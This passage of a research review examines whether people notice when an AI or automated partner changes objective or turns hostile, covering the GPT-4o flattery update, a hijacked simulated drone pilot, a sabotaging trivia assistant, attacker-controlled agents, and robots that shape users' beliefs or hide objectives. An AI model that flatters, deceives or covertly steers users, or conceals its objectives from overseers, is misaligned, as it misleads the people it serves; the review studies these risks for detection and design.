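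OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results. The forum summary reports that the new version did well in automated evaluations and in a limited trial with some users. Expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", and OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight. A trial that records whether people like a model's answers is a poor way to detect flattery, because people may like being flattered. The testers had no score to support their impressions, but they were comparing the model with what they expected of it.

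Regular users had some reason to expect changes. Willison (2025) noted a few days later that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. A user who thought of GPT-4o as one fixed product was in effect assuming a hazard rate of zero, meaning no chance of change, and would have been inclined to attribute the first few compliments to something other than an update.

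Complaints about flattery also don't show what people thought had caused it. One user might have decided that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking, and another that the model had developed a fault. Only the first would have suspected a new objective, and therefore other changes unrelated to flattery, such as attempts to prolong conversations.

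## Do people notice when a partner system has been turned against them?

OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering by accident, and users could see the change in ordinary conversations. Someone who deliberately turns a system against its users has a reason to hide the change. They can leave most of the system's behaviour as it was, so that few of its actions reveal the change. Several experiments have paired people with a system like this. In two of them, people had worked with the partner for some time before it turned hostile, so they already had a belief about it to revise.

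### The hijacked pilot

In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019), teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. Two students acted as navigator and photographer. The researchers told them that the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was a trained experimenter in another room who typed messages with a limited vocabulary. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, a week or two apart. Near the end of the tenth mission, the pilot flew towards a known threat while claiming to be going somewhere else. In the experiment's scenario, a cyber-attack had taken control of the pilot, but nobody told the students.

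A team coped with the hijack if either student noticed the route and messaged "intelligence", a role played by another experimenter. McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that 41 per cent of teams did this, compared with success rates of 65 per cent for failures of the team's displays and 64 per cent for the pilot's ordinary mistakes.

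The publications give different numbers of teams. McNeese and colleagues report 22, as does Lematta's (2019) thesis on the same experiment, *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*. Demir, McNeese and Cooke report 20. McNeese and colleagues excluded two teams from one analysis because those teams had scored well but overcome few failures. Lematta also excluded two, but one was for measurement error and the other for very poor performance. The lower count probably reflects these exclusions. The 41 per cent must refer to all 22 teams, because 9 out of 22 is 41 per cent and no whole number of teams out of 20 gives that figure.

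Nine teams reported the aircraft's route, but they may not have concluded that the pilot was hostile. During training, experimenters had shown the navigator the dangerous waypoint and told them to alert intelligence if the aircraft headed for it. A navigator could follow that instruction without forming a view of why the pilot was going there.

The students also had good reason to blame incompetence. In Lematta's schedule, the pilot made a mistake in every mission from the second onwards. In five missions it misunderstood information about a waypoint, and in the other four it moved on before the photographer had taken a picture. A pilot that had misread five waypoints could easily misread another, and its messages would then also name the wrong destination.

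The other 13 teams may never have noticed where the aircraft was going. The last mission was busier than the earlier ones, and the navigator's training was at least a week old. Demir, McNeese and Cooke compare one team that overcame every failure with one that did badly. Everyone in the successful team kept sending messages during the hijack, whereas the other team's photographer either did not anticipate what teammates needed or did not know that anything was wrong. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) also compares one successful and one unsuccessful team, and finds that the successful one communicated more flexibly. With only one team of each kind, neither comparison can show whether better communication led to detection or detection led to better communication. But a student who didn't see the route had no reason to revise their mental model,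 like the airline pilots who never looked at a new mode.

Even the pilot's honest mistakes were hard to recognise. Demir, McNeese and colleagues found in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* that teams recovered better from display failures than from the pilot's mistakes. They suggest that display failures were more obvious, that the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to identify, or that students trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. Only the last explanation involves holding on to a belief. The researchers left the hijack out of this analysis because it happened only once.

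The students filled in a trust questionnaire in each session. Their trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 in the first session to 3.54 in the second, on a five-point scale. By the end of the second session they had been through a dozen more planned failures as well as the hijack, so the fall could have had many causes. One item asked whether they would give the pilot the benefit of the doubt if someone questioned its motives. Students were less willing to do this for the pilot (3.21) than for each other (3.76). This item was the study's closest measure of beliefs about intent, but the published averages combine both sessions, so they can't show whether those beliefs changed.

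### A quiz assistant that turned hostile

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three university students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI, and then learned the correct answer. The team scored only the points it had given to whoever was right, so if all three students gave the AI 30 per cent of their points and it was wrong, the team lost 30 per cent of that round's possible score.

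For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. For the last fifteen, the researchers changed its objective to damaging the team, and it gave a wrong answer when it calculated that doing so would cause the most harm. The students did not know about the change.

The researchers used two versions of the hostile AI. The 13 teams that faced the first version gave its answers clearly fewer points over the rounds, while the 12 teams that faced the second gave its answers only slightly fewer. The first version also did more damage, pushing scores well below the level the researchers projected from the first ten rounds. The drop with the second version could have been chance (p = 0.12).

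Musaffar and colleagues write that teams learned to distrust the AI quickly, but too late to avoid serious harm. They did not compare the teams with an ideal observer, who might not have been much faster. If the AI's accuracy fell from 75 to 40 per cent, each wrong answer would multiply the odds of a change by 2.4, and each right answer would nearly halve them. In a typical run of five rounds, with three wrong answers and two right ones, the odds would only quadruple. An observer who initially thought a change was 5 per cent likely would put it at about 45 per cent after ten such rounds and 76 per cent after all fifteen.

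Influence points are also an imperfect measure of trust. A student who knows the answer to a question will give the AI few points when it is wrong, however much they trust it in general. The AI's points can therefore fall as it gives more wrong answers, even if nobody's trust in it changes. The researchers plotted the points for the answer the AI had chosen, which may include points for teammates who chose the same one. Still, the points declined as mistakes accumulated, which suggests the students were learning something.

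The students may have learned only that the AI was often wrong. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that trust fell quickly because students expected a lot after using systems such as ChatGPT, and because a mistake on an easy question was especially damaging. Both reasons concern the AI's ability. The researchers could also predict students' points well from a record of who had been right and wrong, without modeling beliefs about intent. According to the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie*, a simpler model based on cognitive psychology did nearly as well. This doesn't prove that nobody suspected sabotage, because suspicion would also have grown with each wrong answer.

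Language models that replayed the same games had similar trouble. Musaffar and colleagues gave them the record of right and wrong answers, the students' chat and everyone's choices, and asked them to divide the points. Three models scored slightly worse than the students overall and one scored slightly better. All four did worse in the hostile rounds, so human stubbornness alone does not explain the students' losses.

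Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, gave language models records of the same 25 teams, without the trivia questions, and asked them directly whether the AI was behaving maliciously. Given ten rounds, the two best models, o3 and GPT-4.1, were right just over 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Given only one round and no extra training, the models called every round harmless. That is a reasonable judgement of a single wrong answer, since the AI had always been wrong a quarter of the time.

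The records clearly contained signs of the change, but some came from the students, since the records included the chat and the influence points. A model could therefore have picked out the hostile rounds from students' complaints. The models also had to choose between "helpful" and "malicious", so they might have labeled an AI malicious when it had only become worse at trivia.

### Agents that were compromised from the start

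Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people with AI agents that were working for an attacker. Each participant completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing taxi fares. The agents' output contained errors that served the attacker or misled the user. For example, one agent added $10 to a rival taxi company's fare, and another exaggerated a patient's risk of depression. The researchers did not tell participants about the attacks beforehand. They asked them whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

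Only 8.6 per cent of participants given the weakest warning perceived the attacks, though the paper's summary gives this as the figure for all participants. The rate was 20.0 and 25.0 per cent in the groups given stronger warnings, and 14.1 per cent overall. Elsewhere, the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, as having perceived an attack. The lower figures may be percentages of tasks in which an attack was perceived, and the higher one may include anyone who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, roughly 100 people for each warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The overall rate of 14.1 per cent fits only the second set.

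Most participants used AI regularly, and 97 per cent said beforehand that they had at least moderate trust in AI to complete tasks accurately. But every task included an attack, so they never worked with an honest version of these agents. The results therefore concern initial trust, and don't show how quickly people revise a belief about a partner they know.

Someone who had used an agent for a year might do better, because they would know what its work usually looked like, or worse, because they had stopped checking it. One participant, a teacher, had thought that AI's work needed checking two or three times, but decided that "this was just fine".

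Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24 per cent of people with the notice at the start said they had seen it. With 60 people in each of the other two groups, the difference between 20 and 25 per cent could easily be due to chance. The interrupting alert appeared when something looked wrong, so people who then reported a problem may not have found it themselves.

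The alert helped most when people could check the output easily. Compared with the notice at the start, it raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3 to 40 per cent for cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 per cent for web searches. For travel plans and email, which took more effort to check, the share rose only from 7.9 and 9.3 per cent, respectively, to 15 per cent. Warnings could also backfire, as people who saw the stronger ones but noticed no problem often said that they trusted AI more. One said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

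People who reported little trust in an agent's output noticed a problem in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for those who reported more. But they rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing the problem may have lowered it. Trust before the experiment made no difference in one analysis, but in another, the people who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust.

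### Suspicion with and without an alarm

An alarm can also fail. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, tested 32 air-force officers in eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle. Cyber-attacks affected the vehicle in some scenarios. An automated "sentinel" could alert the officer, but it sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alarm. The researchers measured the officers' suspicion and the quality and speed of their decisions.

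Officers became more suspicious when an attack came with an alert, but not when an alert came alone. They seem to have checked the alert against what the vehicle was doing, and 95.3 per cent of their responses to false alarms were highly desirable. When an attack came without an alert, they still became more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and their decisions varied widely. The researchers classed 21.9 per cent of these responses as over-reliance on the system and another 17.2 per cent as less desirable.

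These officers did better than the drone teams, even though Gay and colleagues point out that military operators normally learn to trust their systems. The officers had an alarm for detecting attacks, so they knew an attack was possible. The students with the hijacked pilot had only an instruction about one waypoint, and the students in the trivia game had no warning.

Officers who were more suspicious performed worse overall, but that doesn't show that suspicion caused the worse performance. A confusing scenario would make people both more suspicious and slower to decide.

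### A faulty partner or a hostile one?

Someone who stops relying on a hostile system may still think it is only faulty. Suppose an intruder sets a warehouse robot to delay one customer's orders, and a packer blames a worn motor. The packer may stop using the robot for urgent orders, but would probably still believe its reports of where it has been.

If a worn motor would cause as many late deliveries as the intruder, the packer would have to look at whose orders are late to tell the two apart. Suppose the customer places a tenth of all orders. A tenth of the delays from a worn motor would affect that customer, but 90 per cent of the delays from the intruder's robot might. Each delay would then be nine times as likely to affect that customer under sabotage as with a worn motor.

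Worn motors are much more common than intruders, so the packer is right to suspect the motor first. If a worn motor was initially 100 times as likely as sabotage, it would still be slightly more likely after two late orders for that customer. After three, sabotage would be about seven times as likely as a worn motor. A packer who counted late deliveries without noting which customer they were for would not be able to tell that sabotage had become the likelier cause.

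Most of the measures in these experiments can't separate the two explanations, because people would respond in much the same way to either:

| What researchers recorded | Someone who suspects a fault | Someone who suspects hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Message to intelligence (McNeese and colleagues) | Sends it | Sends it |
| Influence points (Musaffar and colleagues) | Gives the AI few or none | Gives the AI few or none |
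| Noticing anything unusual (Li and colleagues) | Says yes | Says yes |
| Description of the problem (Li and colleagues) | Describes a mistake | Describes manipulation |
| Suspicion (Gay and colleagues) | May rise | Rises |

The written descriptions are the most useful of these. Li and colleagues asked anyone who had noticed something to explain what seemed wrong, and checked whether the explanation matched the attack. With the weakest warning, only 2.7 per cent of participants identified the attack correctly, about a third of those who noticed anything. The others who noticed something may have thought the agent had made a mistake, or suspected an attack but been unable to say how it worked. Suspicion is closer than trust to a belief about intent, but an officer can also feel suspicious because they don't know what is going on.

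It would help to ask people directly to rate how likely it is that the partner is faulty, that it is working towards a different goal, and that someone has taken control of it. In the study of a robot that couldn't finish its task, participants similarly answered separate questions about the robot's goal and the cause of its failure. Because these questions may suggest possibilities people hadn't considered, it is safer to ask first for an explanation in their own words and offer the list afterwards.

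Researchers could also let people act on the difference between a hostile adviser and a useless one. When there are only two possible answers, people can benefit from a hostile adviser that is usually wrong by doing the opposite of what it recommends, but they should ignore one that is guessing. Players could bet against the human advisers who sometimes wanted them to lose. In the trivia game, students could give the AI zero points but not negative points, so those who thought it useless and those who thought it malicious would have given it the same score.

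Whom people tell about a problem can also suggest whether they suspect a fault or an attack. The packer would call a technician about a worn motor and the security team about an intruder. The drone teams had only one place to report the aircraft's route, so their messages could not show which explanation they believed.

None of these experiments included a comparison group whose partner became equally unreliable through an ordinary fault. In the trivia game, for example, half the teams could have had an AI that gave as many wrong answers, but at random. If students' points fell equally fast in both groups, the students were probably responding to accuracy. If the points fell faster with the hostile AI, the students might have noticed that its mistakes came at the worst moments. But larger losses could also have made them more cautious, so the researchers would still need to ask them why.

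## What helps people revise their model sooner?

Researchers can test why people revise slowly by removing a suspected cause and seeing whether they speed up. If pilots notice more mode changes when a device vibrates on their wrist, they were probably missing changes because the display didn't catch their attention. If people judge an update more accurately after watching the old and new versions side by side, they probably lacked evidence. But clearer signals should help under almost any explanation, so looking at what a remedy fails to fix is often more useful.

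### Announcing the change

In the 747 study, pilots often had not looked at a new mode 20 seconds after it appeared. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether a signal on the skin would work better. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), 21 flight instructors each used a simulator whose automation changed modes by itself. A third had only the usual visual signal, a third had only a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both. Pilots with the visual signal alone noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. In one case, the vibration also cut response time from about five seconds to two.

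These pilots knew that mode changes would happen, because detecting them was part of their task. Those who missed a change needed something to draw their attention to it at the right moment; they were not holding on to an old belief.

In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter also describes an experiment with coloured signals at the edge of pilots' vision. These helped, but pilots still missed many changes when they were busy managing the automation. With vibrations, they noticed almost every change even when busy. Neither kind of signal made pilots worse at following the flight path or spotting other aircraft. The vibrations also showed which of two changes had happened, by occurring on either the inner or outer wrist, and pilots misread only 7 of 168.

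However, pilots can't learn what a mode does from a vibration. Nine pilots in the 747 study looked at the label for the mode that would stop their aircraft descending and did nothing about it. If they didn't know what the label meant, drawing their attention to it sooner would not have helped.

The fuller car display in Monsaingeon and colleagues' study was meant to explain as well as alert. Before a sharp bend, for example, it showed a picture of the bend and a message to slow down. Drivers with this display knew more about the automation's limits in bends, scoring 6.2 out of 10 compared with 4.3 for drivers with the basic one. They also knew more about its limits in traffic jams (3.8 compared with 2.0), but not in fog or on roads with worn markings. The researchers suggest that drivers had too little time to read the messages about fog and worn markings, which appeared for only 3 seconds,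 compared with 20 before bends and 8 in traffic jams.

Knowing more did not make people drive better in bends. In fog, drivers with the fuller display stayed closer to the centre of the lane after the steering assistance stopped (about 0.30 metres away, compared with 0.43), although they knew no more about the assistance's limits. They may have reacted to the signal without learning from it. Getting a driver to take over now may therefore require a different display from teaching the driver to expect the problem next time.

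Users of AI products often get no signal that the system has changed. In Mohanty, Lim and Luther's *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), online participants searched for matches to historical photographs while the face-recognition model behind the search could switch between a 2017 version and a 2021 version. Nobody told them about the switches, and they had difficulty noticing them. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying people in American Civil War photographs could choose between the two versions themselves, and they developed conflicting theories about how the versions differed. Both versions had the same objective, but a change of objective would probably cause a similar problem, because people who know that something has changed still have to work out what.

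### From a notice to a demonstration

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared a written notice with demonstrations. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, and the system selected a possible update, the available version that best matched their corrections. The researchers had trained these versions with different rewards and penalties, so, unlike in most other experiments, an update could change the agent's objective.

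One group received only a text notice of each update and moved to the new version automatically. The other groups watched the new version side by side with the old one, then could accept or reject it. They watched the two versions play on either the board they had just used, a random board, or the board where the versions' scores differed most. Before these comparisons, the researchers warned people that updates could make the agent worse. They then measured whether people could tell which version was better.

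Demonstrations on the board with the biggest difference helped most, especially when an update had made the agent worse. They also countered people's tendency to assume that their feedback had improved the agent. A warning and an ordinary demonstration helped less, which suggests that people lacked diagnostic evidence.

For example, collecting a blue ball earned 4 points, touching lava lost 3, and each step lost 0.1. Suppose lava lies between the agent and a blue ball. A version trained with a small penalty for lava might go straight through in 20 steps and score −1. A more cautious version might go around in 30 steps and score 1. Without lava in the way, both would take the same path, so a demonstration would not help people tell them apart.

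### Choosing behaviour that reveals the objective

A system can also teach people its objective from scratch by choosing informative situations to show them. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) did this with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. The car's objective was a weighted sum of features such as its distance from another car, its acceleration and how much it turned. The weights never changed and participants had no earlier experience of the car, so the study did not test how people replace an objective they have already learned.

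The method assumes that people use inverse planning. If θ is a possible set of weights, then

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

The car picks each new situation to raise the probability of the true weights as much as possible, and its choice depends on how it models the person. A perfect observer would rule out any weights under which the car's path was not exactly the best one, and needed only one example to learn the true weights. Real people can't judge paths so precisely. In the version that worked best, the modeled person rules out weights only if they would have produced a path that looks clearly different from the one the person saw.

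The researchers tested several versions on 161 people. After watching the examples, participants predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. They did better with examples chosen by the best version than with the single example meant for a perfect observer (p = 0.025), but not clearly better than with randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). The number of examples made almost no difference.

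One reason was that people generalised too far. If they had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse than people who had seen neither. When the researchers added examples of each kind of manoeuvre, the method did beat random examples, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons.

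A well-chosen trip could help the packer revise their model much sooner. In the earlier example with a hazard rate of 0.05, an ordinary flat trip lowered the packer's confidence in the old objective from 0.97 to 0.81. If the robot made its first trip in a situation where an energy-saving robot is 16 times as likely to take the flat route, the packer's confidence would fall to 0.44. But a packer who saw only flat trips might conclude that the robot never uses the ramp. The robot should also show a case where it still does, such as when a spill blocks the flat route.

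### Explaining the smallest difference

A system can correct people's model directly instead of leaving them to infer the objective. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a plan seems strange when it is the best one in the robot's model but not in the person's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one there too. The method searches for the smallest such change.

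One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may fall over. Someone who doesn't know this will think tucking wastes time. Telling them that one fact is enough for the plan to make sense.

The warehouse robot's change of objective can be written as a change in what each action costs. The packer counts minutes, while the robot now counts units of energy:

| Action | Cost in the packer's model | Cost in the robot's model |
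|---|---|---|
| Take the ramp | 2 | 9 |
| Take the flat route | 3 | 4 |
| Wait for a second order | 5 | 1 |

The robot takes the flat route because it gives that route a penalty of 4 and the ramp a penalty of 9. The packer thinks the penalties are 3 for the flat route and 2 for the ramp, and so expects the robot to take the ramp. Correcting only the flat route's penalty would not change this expectation, since 2 is still less than 4. If only the ramp's penalty is corrected, the packer compares 9 with 3 and expects the flat route. The smallest explanation is therefore "the ramp has a higher penalty than you think".

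This explains the trip but not the change of objective. A packer could easily take it to mean that the motor struggles on the ramp, and would be surprised again when the robot waited for a second order. "The robot now saves energy" would explain both, but the method counts it as three corrections. A developer could avoid this by giving the objective its own entry in the model, so that changing it counts as one correction.

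The method also assumes that the robot knows what the packer currently believes. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn this, which is difficult if the packer hasn't said anything.

In a 2018 follow-up, Chakraborti and colleagues tested such explanations with people in a simulated search and rescue. In one experiment, 22 people explained a robot's routes to a teammate with an out-of-date map. Most listed every difference between the maps when free to include as much as they liked, but when asked to be brief, most gave only the smallest set of corrections that justified the route.

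Another 27 people then acted as the teammate and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible. They gained 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who requested an explanation judged the route correctly, and they could usually tell when an explanation did not fully prove that a route was the best. However, the researchers did not compare them with people who had to judge the same routes without explanations.

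The results suggest that people can use a correction quickly once they have it, so missing information is a more likely cause of their surprise than anchoring. But the participants had just received the map and knew it might be wrong. Someone who had relied on it for a year might find it harder to give up. The robot's goals also stayed the same, and people may not treat a corrected goal like a corrected map, although the algorithm does.

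### Planning around how people learn

The methods above choose what to show or explain. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, also model how a person's beliefs change with each new experience. If θ is the person's internal model, x is the state of the world and u is what the person does, then

θ at the next step = f(θ at the start, every x so far including the latest, every u so far)

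The researchers trained a neural network to estimate f, the rule by which a person updates their model, from recordings of people learning a task. This let them avoid assuming that f was Bayes' rule or something much less accurate. The robot then treats the person's beliefs as part of the situation it is planning for, like the position of an object. When its purpose is to teach, it loses reward for any error in the person's model and for overriding the person's commands, so it intervenes only when the improvement in the person's model outweighs the penalty for overriding them.

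The researchers tested this with a robot arm that people steered by pointing a finger at a webcam. The arm drifted to one side, and participants had to learn to correct for this while moving it between four points. Twelve people provided recordings to train the network. Ten others then tried the task with and without teaching. The arm drifted in a different direction in each condition, and they had three attempts of about a minute in each.

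With teaching, people's own commands were closer to the ideal ones (F(1,19) = 12.9, p = 0.001). They did not feel they had performed better (p = 0.69) or understood the arm better (p = 0.30). The researchers think the sessions may have been too short for people to notice the difference. Participants may also have adjusted their hand movements without forming a belief they could describe. They were learning how the arm moved, and its objective did not change.

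The robot taught people by exaggerating the drift at first. Suppose the arm drifts 2 centimetres, and a person who expects no drift corrects their estimate by 40 per cent of the error each time. They will estimate 0.8 centimetres after one movement and 1.3 after two. If the robot doubles the drift on the first movement only, they will estimate 1.6 centimetres and then 1.8. So people may learn slowly partly because ordinary errors are small. But someone who corrects 80 per cent of the error would overshoot, estimating 3.2 centimetres after the exaggerated movement. The researchers' network learned from a group of people, so it could exaggerate the drift too much for anyone who learns unusually fast.

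### When more information does not help

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) found no measurable benefit from showing people what their AI partner believed. Each participant walked to one of several workstations, and the AI had to work out which one and bring the right tool. Some participants could always see which stations the AI still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and others could not see it. The AI's objective stayed the same, and it showed participants its guesses about their goal, not information about its own objective.

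Among the 279 people in the analysis, the three groups needed about the same number of steps (p = 0.97) and about as much time (p = 0.93). Their satisfaction scores did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11). The evidence for the boost in perceived collaboration mentioned in the paper's title comes instead from written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. About half of those who could always see the AI's guesses described trying to influence it, while 36 per cent of those who could not see them described being confused.

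Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded people at critical moments, although reported workload was similar in all three groups. A simpler explanation is that people could already see where the AI was going. Many people without the display still realised that the AI was responding to their movements, so the display may have added little. The packer would likewise gain little from a screen that showed "flat route" while the robot was visibly turning onto it.

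### The costs of prompting revision

If frequent announcements rarely matter, people may learn to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose a warehouse announces 50 software updates a year and only one changes the robot's objective. A packer who skips all the notices will be right to do so 49 times out of 50. A simulator experiment can't show whether a pilot would still respond to a wrist vibration after feeling it on every flight for a year.

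*How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation* describes a test in which air traffic controllers received sounds and vibrations as well as images from a remote airport. They reacted faster to alerts about specific events, such as an aircraft entering a runway when it shouldn't. But constant signals not tied to such events seemed to disturb them, particularly if they were used to a soundproofed tower, and the extra signals appeared to increase their workload.

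Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) found in *Augmented Visual Feedback* that a diagram showing whether two aircraft were on course to collide helped novices detect conflicts. But novices who had the diagram spent much of their time looking at it, and some misunderstood it and saw conflicts that did not exist. The drivers with the fuller car display also reported a higher workload (21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2).

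Grading alerts by importance can reduce these drawbacks. Sarter describes alarms that show whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, which helps busy operators decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. A robot's developer could similarly compare the old and new settings on the next day's orders and interrupt the packer only if the routes would differ.

Frequent notices could also make people revise too readily. A packer who reads about changes every week may start to expect them and mistake one ordinary detour for a new objective.

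Demonstrations can mislead in a similar way if they show only the most dramatic difference. Suppose a new version of the ball-collecting agent scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 5 points less on the 18th. The new version is better on average, but a demonstration on only the 18th board would make it look worse.

A more serious risk is that a system that can shape people's beliefs will give them false ones. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, and only the robot's sensors could detect which tray had room. Nobody had instructed the robot to change the person's mind, but it did so because a person who wanted the tray with room would need less help later. If the sensors had been faulty, the same planning would have steered the person towards a full tray. The researchers also warn that their network could misread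 an individual's biases and lead the robot to influence that person in unintended ways.

Model reconciliation offers some protection, because each correction has to match the robot's own model. That prevents the robot from inventing a reason, but not from passing on its own mistakes or leaving out facts the packer would want to know. Zahedi and colleagues also describe systems that choose their behaviour to hide their objectives from adversaries, sometimes while making those objectives clear to allies. An intruder who controlled the warehouse robot could use the same techniques against the packer, and could also switch off the robot's notices about changed objectives. Those notices are therefore safer if they come from a separate system that the robot can't alter.

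People may not notice when a system is shaping their beliefs. The participants who learned from the robot arm did not feel they had learned more, so they might not have noticed a false lesson either. A developer could check for false beliefs by asking people to predict what the system will do in situations the system did not choose, and comparing their answers with what it actually does.
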